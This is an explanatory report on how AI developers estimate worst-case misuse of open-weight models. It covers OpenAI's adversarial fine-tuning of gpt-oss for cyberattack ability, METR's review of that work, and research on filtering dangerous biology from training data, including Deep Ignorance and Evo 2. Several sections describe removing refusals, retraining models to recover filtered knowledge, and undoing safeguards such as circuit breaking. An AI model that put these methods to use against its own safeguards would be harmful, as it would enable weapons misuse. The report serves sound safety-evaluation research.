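On the professional set, the cyber-trained gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the error bars. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. The testers calculated the error bars by resampling the attempts on each challenge. This accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for the choice of challenges, so the real uncertainty is larger than the error bars show.

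No model, including o3, solved any of the five ranges without help, according to both OpenAI's paper and its model card. This is the result that matters most for a model acting alone. Wallace and colleagues write in the paper that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, which implies some successes with them, but OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved a range even with hints. The paper used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, which may explain part of the difference.

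As in biology, the argument about absolute risk is that gpt-oss was at or below o3's level, and o3 was below High. The argument is stronger here because OpenAI judged o3 to be well below High in cybersecurity. However, the tests provide almost no evidence on marginal risk, because the testers compared gpt-oss only with o3. They didn't run DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 on the challenges, so the scores don't show whether gpt-oss was more useful to attackers than the open models already available.

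### Why the training added so little

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but neither could help much on the cybersecurity tests. The original gpt-oss never refused a cyber task, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. The tests were competition puzzles and simulations, so the model might still have refused a request to attack a real company.

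Browsing didn't help much either. Wallace and colleagues used a language model to review the attempts and found that the trained gpt-oss did not try to browse in 74% of them. Browsing found something that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Competition organisers invent the flaws, so no web page describes them once the testers have blocked the solutions.

Most of the failures came from weaknesses in general agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. The model managed its time badly, starting commands that ran too long, misunderstanding the time limits on its tools, and guessing at the answer instead of continuing to work. It also made mistakes when using tools, such as misreading their output format. It dropped promising approaches too early, and on the ranges it made too little use of the hints. Wallace and colleagues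 were not surprised that cyber training did not fix these weaknesses, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general agency before the experiment.

This explanation fits the reported failures, but the experiment didn't test it directly. One way to test it would have been to train gpt-oss further on long tasks of all kinds and check whether its cyber scores rose. An adversary might try the same training and gain more from it than from training on another few hundred security puzzles.

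### Other ways to raise the score

The testers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in case reinforcement learning had missed something. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by an internal predecessor of o3. In a second version, gpt-oss reworded each message before training on it, which brought the text closer to its own writing. Neither version helped.

The second method needed no training. At each step, gpt-oss proposed several next actions and chose the one it considered best. This brought only minor gains, perhaps because a model that abandons good approaches is also bad at recognizing them. Wallace and colleagues report that none of their additional methods improved the score by more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss to o3's level.

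All of these attempts used fairly simple software around the model. The testers list specialised attack software and a team of different models as ways an adversary might do better, but they tried neither. OpenAI therefore describes its CTF and range scores as likely lower bounds.

### How many retries an attacker would need

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's scores on the professional challenges:

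pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α reflects how much attempts tend to fail together. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If α is below 1, the attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, and k attempts give the same chance of success as only k^α independent ones.

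They estimated from this curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They didn't publish the fitted values of p and α, so the following example assumes a p of 0.2 purely for illustration.

If the attempts were independent, a 75% chance of at least one success would require the chance that all k attempts fail, (0.8)^k, to fall to 0.25. This happens at k = 6.2, so seven attempts would be enough. For 367 attempts to give the same result, 367^α has to equal 6.2, which makes α about 0.31. The 367 attempts would then be equivalent to about six independent ones.

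| Attempts | Solved if attempts are independent (α = 1) | Solved if attempts fail together (α ≈ 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 79% | 33% |
| 12 | 93% | 38% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 60% |
| 367 | nearly 100% | 75% |

The low α makes sense if gpt-oss misses the same thing every time it attempts a given challenge, or if the challenges vary in difficulty, because the model then solves the easy ones in the first few attempts and later attempts are spent on the hard ones.

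The figure of 367 is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call the method naive. If the fit uses the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI normally makes, it extrapolates to more than 20 times as many. The formula also approaches 100% as k grows, which assumes that the model can eventually solve every challenge. If it can't solve some of them, the true curve levels off below 100%. Confusingly, a chart caption in the paper associates hundreds of attempts with a score of 50%. Under the formula, reaching 75% takes at least twice as many attempts as reaching 50%, unless retries work better than independent attempts, so 50% should take no more than about 184.

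Whether an attacker can make hundreds of attempts depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can download the code, run the model on it repeatedly, and test each result on a private copy. Failed attempts use computing time but alert nobody. On a live system, each failure can set off an alarm, lock an account or lead the defenders to fix the weakness. Wallace and colleagues therefore consider hundreds of attempts feasible for well-resourced actors working offline, but think that needing so many would probably deter anyone who has to stay undetected. Retries help much more with the route to High that involves finding flaws than with the one that involves carrying out a whole attack.

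### OpenAI's cyber ratings since August 2025

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. Within six months, this was no longer true of OpenAI's newest models.

The first large change came in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed model for long programming tasks. OpenAI reported that it passed four of the five ranges used on gpt-oss, all of which GPT-5, released in the same month as gpt-oss, had failed. OpenAI had changed the scoring so that one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because a pass@12 of 0% means that no attempt succeeded. OpenAI's CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over the same three months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI still rated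 the new model below High, partly because it didn't exploit flaws in real web applications consistently enough.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, taken because the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on CTF challenges, but it improved on long operations, passing 12 of the 15 ranges then in use, compared with its predecessor's eight. Irregular, a security company, also tested the model for OpenAI. Its *Model Evaluation* found the model strong on well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning, and the model completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

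OpenAI moved to the next level, Critical, about seven months later. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra, and on September 1 it confirmed the first Critical rating. A model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, but OpenAI's published evidence is mostly about finding flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown weaknesses in a hardened web browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had reported.

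These ratings apply to closed models and do not change the August 2025 finding about gpt-oss, but they show how quickly a developer's conclusion about "current models" becomes outdated.

### What weak general agency means for stronger models

If gpt-oss failed mainly because it could not stay on track through long tasks, its cyber ability was limited by a general skill that every developer is trying to improve for ordinary customers. A later open model could be much better at cyberattacks without any security training, just because it is a better agent. Developers would find this hard to prevent, because the persistence and planning that help an attacker also make a model useful for programming.

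GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored much higher than GPT-5 on the ranges, which supports this view. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of commands and results in a cyber task quickly fills it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep track of a task across several context windows, and names this ability as one of the main causes of the higher scores.

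Irregular tested the same model but made little use of this feature. OpenAI reports that in those tests GPT-5.1-Codex-Max performed about as well as GPT-5 or slightly worse, solving none of the six hard challenges while GPT-5 solved one. Irregular and OpenAI used different challenges, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that running a model with the wrong software can leave a large elicitation gap.

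A score of 0% is also a poor guide to how much stronger a model would have to be to succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts before a technical problem stopped the twelfth. Long attacks tend to produce such jumps because a model has to get every step right. On a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 67%. Hints and partial solutions, which OpenAI included in its ranges, are useful because they can show progress before a model solves anything alone.

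Cyber training added little to gpt-oss, but it may add more to stronger models. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with additional training in finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even counting only tasks that Astra had not refused, so the gain can't be due only to fewer refusals. The stronger base model may not be the only reason the gain was larger than for gpt-oss, because OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber as a product for approved security testers and probably trained it on more and better data than the 264 puzzles it used on gpt-oss. But a developer that skipped cyber training in its own worst-case test because it had added almost nothing to gpt-oss could badly underestimate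 a model that already works well as an agent.

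## gpt-oss: the outside review and the decision to release

Before running its final fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to look for weaknesses in the method. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. METR examined the design of OpenAI's experiments but ran none of its own. It published an account of its part in October 2025, about eleven weeks after the release.

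### What METR could see and recommend

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of another model, o4-mini, taking the tests after malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers then questioned the researchers for an hour. The training of gpt-oss came afterwards, so their advice could still change the experiment. However, METR had to judge the gpt-oss results from the published paper, and lists no gpt-oss transcripts among the material it received. Transcripts help a reviewer see whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because the test software interfered.

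OpenAI also restricted what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk and propose either better elicitation or additional tests. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. These limits probably ruled out an uplift study with novices and a large set of training tasks built from real software flaws. An earlier version of the guidelines had invited ideas for reducing the risk as well as measuring it. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

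METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says its conclusions stayed the same but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to its request for clear risk thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. As a result, readers can't see what changed on risk thresholds, the one urgent point that METR considers unresolved.

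### The six urgent recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of repairing faulty experiments. OpenAI's o3, which METR describes as close to High, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought this test could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

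| METR's recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed a version that had overstated performance and reran all the models |
| Train on biology data that more closely resembles ProtocolQA | Added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing during the test | Published charts of repeated answers and attempts |
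| State the computing power, expertise and data assumed for low-resource actors | Described its assumed adversary in the paper |
| Separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability | Reported scores for a version with only its refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for High and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA adds but published no criteria |

METR counts the request for criteria as partly addressed and the other five as implemented.

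The reliability checks probably improved the final estimate the most. Besides correcting ProtocolQA, OpenAI reran o3 with a list of blocked websites and confirmed that gpt-oss never refused to answer the questions. OpenAI also lists TroubleshootingBench among its responses to the reviewers. The review therefore improved one of the two tests that OpenAI's case mainly depends on and helped create the other.

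Wallace and colleagues made the extra training data by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. Making the data this way was quick, but the errors may have been less varied than the mistakes people make in a laboratory. Training on a set written by experienced scientists would have been a better test of whether an adversary could teach the model this skill.

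OpenAI did more testing with repeated attempts than METR's account suggests. METR mentions only the chart of majority voting in biology, but the paper also has charts for the cybersecurity challenges.

OpenAI's response on low-resource actors was less complete. METR had asked about people with few resources, but the adversary in the paper has strong infrastructure and a seven-figure computing budget. OpenAI left cost estimates for later work. Someone with much less money could still get most of the improvement in biology, since it came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but the paper gives no cost for either step.

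### How much of the advice OpenAI took

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8: 5 of 7 on elicitation, 2 of 6 on additional tests, 0 of 1 on reducing the risk, and 1 of 3 requests for other information. The difference may be the request for criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR does not.

In the model card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, with no separate total for METR, and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked high-urgency. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, SecureBio and Kang made only five, but they would have to account for six of the 12 urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, or two reviewers may have rated the same suggestion differently. By either organisation's count, OpenAI adopted about half of the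 advice and most of what the reviewers considered urgent.

OpenAI left out four of METR's six recommendations for additional tests, more than in any other category. METR does not describe these four, so readers can't judge whether the tests would have changed the estimate.

### The recommendations OpenAI rejected

OpenAI explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations but does not say who made them. They probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR considers all six of its own urgent recommendations at least partly addressed. OpenAI gives no reasons for the other eight recommendations it did not adopt.

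OpenAI rejected a proposal to generate several answers or actions in every test and keep the best, a method called best-of-N selection. It had tried a form of this on the cybersecurity challenges and expected little from repeating it elsewhere. That expectation has less support in biology, where OpenAI had tried only majority voting on multiple-choice questions. Best-of-N would have been a natural way to check whether more computation could raise the scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which require written answers.

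Another proposal was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it provided a safety signal that the others did not, and said that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Without ProtocolQA, o3 would have beaten the expert baseline on all the biology tests in METR's count, making it harder for OpenAI to argue that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High.

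The reviewers also suggested measuring what an adversary could do with an open and a closed model together. The adversary could put most questions to a stronger closed model and use gpt-oss only for those the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that its closed models refused none of the harmless proxy tasks except Gryphon Free Response, so it would learn little about real malicious tasks from this measurement. This is a fair description of the tests, but OpenAI still left a plausible form of misuse unmeasured. The release may have added little to this danger, because other open models scored about as well as gpt-oss on Gryphon Free Response and an adversary could use them for the refused questions instead.

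### The threshold nobody outside can check

METR asked OpenAI what would lead it to classify a model as High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process in which test scores are only part of the evidence. When METR raised the issue again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. According to METR, OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

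Preregistering a threshold means fixing it before seeing the results, so that nobody can move it to get the answer they want. Outsiders can rely on this only if they can check what the threshold was and when the developer set it.

A company can preregister thresholds and still judge the evidence as a whole, if crossing a threshold leads to a closer look instead of an automatic decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works roughly this way, since it treats test results as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Some discretion is sensible because tests can be wrong. The early version of ProtocolQA overstated performance, and a rigid cutoff would have carried that error into the decision. But discretion also lets a company that wants to release a model give more weight to the reassuring tests, and outsiders couldn't tell.

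On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 14 percentage points below the median expert and 26 points below the higher expert baseline. It would have needed about 15 more correct answers out of 108 to reach the median expert, or 28 more to reach the higher baseline. OpenAI has not said whether reaching either level would have stopped the release.

It is also unclear how OpenAI combines the tests. gpt-oss beat the human baseline on Gryphon Free Response, an individual expert's score on Tacit Knowledge, and the average human score on a virology test. If passing most of the tests were enough for a High rating, gpt-oss might have received one. OpenAI probably uses a stricter rule, because o3 also passed most of the tests and OpenAI still rated it below High. METR's count of the tests o3 passed depends on the choice of baseline, since o3 beat the individual expert on Tacit Knowledge but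 not the experts' consensus.

METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across releases, but accepts that this is difficult when they add new tests. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and share the updates with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. TroubleshootingBench illustrates the difficulty because OpenAI first used it on gpt-oss. OpenAI gives an "indicative threshold" for that test, the score of the expert at the 80th percentile, but does not explain how much a pass or fail counts towards the overall rating.

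The problem is wider than gpt-oss. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests, so readers have to look for them in the document published with each model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. If the new version changes the criteria for High while the old thresholds stay secret, the gpt-oss rating will be hard to compare with later ones.

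### A company that retrains the model and shares it

METR's review covered only the adversary that OpenAI had defined. METR says that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources, who might increase the model's dangerous abilities on purpose or by accident. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then releases the new weights.

The start-up might, without intending any harm, train gpt-oss on its own experimental records to help its scientists, then publish the new model to attract customers or collaborators. Novices could then download a model with much more biological skill than the versions OpenAI had tested. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss allows companies to modify and redistribute the model.

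Companies already retrain and publish other developers' models. Wallace and colleagues cite R1 1776, Perplexity's "uncensored" version of DeepSeek R1. Perplexity changed which questions the model would answer rather than adding biological skill, but a model with added biological skill could be distributed the same way.

OpenAI had some reason to set a limit, since no developer can test every future modification. A well-funded company could retrain DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 instead of gpt-oss, so this scenario weakens OpenAI's claim about marginal risk less than its claim about absolute risk. OpenAI estimated what one adversary with a seven-figure budget could add to gpt-oss, but the danger to the public also depends on what richer organisations add and then share.

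### How OpenAI decided to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviewed the fine-tuning tests and received METR's recommendations. Under the framework, the group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group's role may have become less fixed since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, but says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

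The main question in 2025 was whether an adversary could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High in biology or cybersecurity. For biology, the framework compares the help a model gives novices, including anyone with a basic relevant technical background, with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Newer open models therefore do not make High harder to reach, even if they already offer similar help.

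A High rating would probably have blocked the release. The framework requires strong safeguards against misuse before a High model goes to outside users, but OpenAI can't monitor or ban people who run a downloaded copy. According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. OpenAI published this conclusion without the group's reasoning.

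OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little once the weights were public. OpenAI's answer was again no, but the model card attributes this finding to the company, not to the Safety Advisory Group. The paper is more cautious, saying that gpt-oss "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

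This second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work. On Tacit Knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 7 points higher than R1 but only about 1 point higher than Kimi K2. A competitor's model, released a few weeks before gpt-oss, therefore strengthened OpenAI's argument that its own release added little, without making gpt-oss any safer.

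Because both answers supported release, OpenAI did not have to decide which mattered more. It has not said what it would have done if gpt-oss had stayed below High but clearly surpassed every other open model in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that small advances can add up over many releases, but they don't propose a limit on how large an advance a single release may make.

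## Removing dangerous knowledge before release: Deep Ignorance and Evo 2

OpenAI's tests estimated how dangerous a nearly finished model could become. A developer can also try to lower the worst case earlier, by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. An adversary who removes the model's refusals then still has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

Several developers, including OpenAI, say that they filter dangerous knowledge out of their pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, point out that none of them has published precise details of what it removed or how it checked the effect. They therefore built their own filter, trained language models with and without it, and tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models. Two other teams tested the filtering of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA whose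 developers had left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. The filtered language models withstood far more retraining than Evo 2 did.

### Filtering the text

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They started from scientific papers that specialists had already collected on such subjects. A language model picked out technical terms from these papers that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and a simple program searched every training document for them. More than 90% of documents passed this check and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then checked whether each of the others contained the unwanted knowledge. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even in the version that used the most.

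The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first check, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weak filter was just as strict in that stage but used the classifier in a shorter final stage, when developers add more high-quality and specialised text. This reduced the share removed in the final stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Both versions removed many harmless documents because the researchers preferred losing good text to missing dangerous text.

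The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and each learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The choice of documents therefore explains differences in their scores much better than in OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini.

### What the filtered models knew

The main test was the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

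| Test (scores in %) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the options were hidden. Their ordinary ability barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improved the model.

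However, the unfiltered model didn't know much biology either. The researchers had trained it only as much as it needed to score 50% on the original WMDP test, so the filter had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out. The results show that filtering can work on a small model, but a leading model learns much more and may be able to work out some of the missing facts.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

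To imitate an adversary, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the specialists' collection of papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which they believed was more than any comparable study had tried. The filtered models still resisted this fine-tuning. The test was demanding because the collection included papers used to write the benchmark's questions.

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with two safeguards that can be added to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its internal processing when it encounters a dangerous topic. The second safeguard adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training so that it learns to withstand such interference. Both safeguards worked about as well as filtering before any tampering, but filtering lasted more than ten times as long as either one under fine-tuning.

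Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. A company that fine-tuned an open model on its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but would be unlikely to restore filtered knowledge.

One attack altered the filtered models' activations while they answered questions. It was surprisingly effective at raising scores when the answer options were visible, but it did not raise them when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack made the models better at exploiting clues in the options, rather than uncovering knowledge of biology.

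The filter's keywords, the retraining papers and the test questions all came from the same collection, which limits the study. The experiment shows that the filter removed the knowledge it targeted, but it provides weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge that the specialists hadn't listed, or that appears in languages the filter handles badly.

### Steps and tokens as a measure of resistance

A training step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. Enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so researchers count how many steps a safeguard withstands. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an adversary with limited computing power, for example enough for 500 steps. Like Wallace and colleagues, they exclude anyone who could train a comparable model from scratch.

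Counts of training steps are hard to compare because the number of tokens per step varies. A step in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment covered about 30,000 tokens, and another team's might cover a tenth as many. Token counts avoid this problem but still don't measure the computing required, which is roughly a hundred times greater per token in a model with a hundred times more weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the expense and expertise needed to retrain the largest open models limit this kind of misuse mainly to well-resourced groups.

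Retraining a small model for 10,000 steps costs little. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. As computing gets cheaper, the same number of steps will deter fewer people, and once one person shares the retrained weights, nobody else has to repeat the training.

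The number of steps also doesn't measure the adversary's skill or data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run thousands. They expect good training data to be the harder part. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, though that included writing test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. They think truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how the quality of an attacker's data affects the recovery of filtered knowledge. The documents that a filter removes would also be useful to an attacker, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release theirs.

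### Safeguards added after training

Before *Deep Ignorance*, researchers mostly tried to make finished models resistant to fine-tuning attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR, which simulates these attacks during training. After each simulated attack, it adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would work less well, while a second objective preserves the model's general ability. When they used an objective from earlier research, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the simulated attacker quickly recovered. A different objective eventually blocked the attacker for the whole simulated run. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

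Later tests of TAR by others were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues did not use it as a comparison, partly because Qi and colleagues (2024) and another team had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Casper and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues as evidence that test results depend on the attacker's training settings, and that a safeguard can survive some attacks but fail against others. A developer who tries only a few unsuitable settings could easily overestimate the safeguard.

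According to Casper and colleagues, developers of these safeguards often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but tests by other teams have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. The 10,000 steps reported for *Deep Ignorance* also come from the developers' own test, so that figure deserves some of the same caution.

*TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such results comparable by running the same nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. It describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic evaluation because studies use different attacks, adversaries and measures. Until developers adopt a common test, a claim that one safeguard lasts ten times longer than another is most informative when the same team attacked both in the same way, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

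### When the prompt contains the answer

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models performed well. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the summary, so filtering and circuit breaking worked best together. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

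This weakness matters because many models, including gpt-oss, can search the web, and filtering the training data does little to stop a model from summarising a dangerous document it finds there.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is so easy to find, a person could find it without the model. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may not know what to search for, which sources to trust or how to combine them, and a capable model could help with all three. But the experiment gave the model the right passage, so the model didn't have to find it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge may also search badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test would show how much protection a filter still gives when the model has a browser.

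### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens from what the model learned. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

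They also found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering documents gave a factor of only about 30. These factors measure how much learning the filter prevented. Restoring the knowledge afterwards could take far less computing, because an attacker can train directly on medical text. In a separate adversarial fine-tuning test, the filter was ten times more robust than a leading method for removing knowledge after training. This result supports O'Brien and colleagues' main finding with a different topic and different models.

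Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This counts against the common worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a dangerous subject if it knows nothing about it.

The trend with size may not continue in larger models. gpt-oss-120b has about 65 times as many weights as the largest model tested. Bigger models can learn more from fewer examples, so a few documents that slip through the filter might teach them what a small model would miss. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

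### How much ability returned to Evo 2

Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter of a sequence. Scientists can use it to estimate the effects of genetic changes or generate new sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, so that the public model would not help anyone design a pathogen.

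Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on a small set of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the same version with a framework they call BioRiskEval. The main results before and after fine-tuning were:

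| Test | Before | After | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues: perplexity on unseen viruses (lower is better) | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 after fine-tuning on harmless viruses |
| Black and colleagues: recognising mutations with a misuse-relevant effect (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | about 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 for a specialised tool |
| Wei and colleagues: correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations (1 is perfect) | 0.034 | 0.164 | similar for a model trained without the filter |

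Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next letter. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Even after fine-tuning, the model was not much better than guessing on viruses it had not seen, and its advantage over the version fine-tuned on harmless viruses was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues had only 12 unseen genomes for this comparison. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, so an attacker with more computing power might get better performance from it.

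The result on mutations is clearer but still modest. Given a random mutation that has the effect and a random one that does not, the model ranks them correctly about 59 times in 100, compared with 80 for the specialised tool. An adversary interested only in this task would do better to use the tool, though Black and colleagues point out that a single retrained Evo 2 might help with many other tasks they didn't test.

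Wei and colleagues found that recovery was faster when the retraining data more closely resembled the test viruses. With close relatives, Evo 2 needed 50 steps, or less than an hour on one processor, to predict the missing viruses as accurately as harmless DNA from its original training. With more distant relatives, its predictions improved partially after 1,000 steps in one case and did not improve significantly after 2,000 steps in another. Reaching the higher score for predicting mutations took about 29 processor-hours.

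### What the hidden layers contained

Wei and colleagues also looked for knowledge inside Evo 2 without retraining it. They used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a property from a model's internal activations. The probe's predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of 0.159 with the measured values, almost as high as that of the model's own predictions after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. For virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes, the highest correlation was 0.46.

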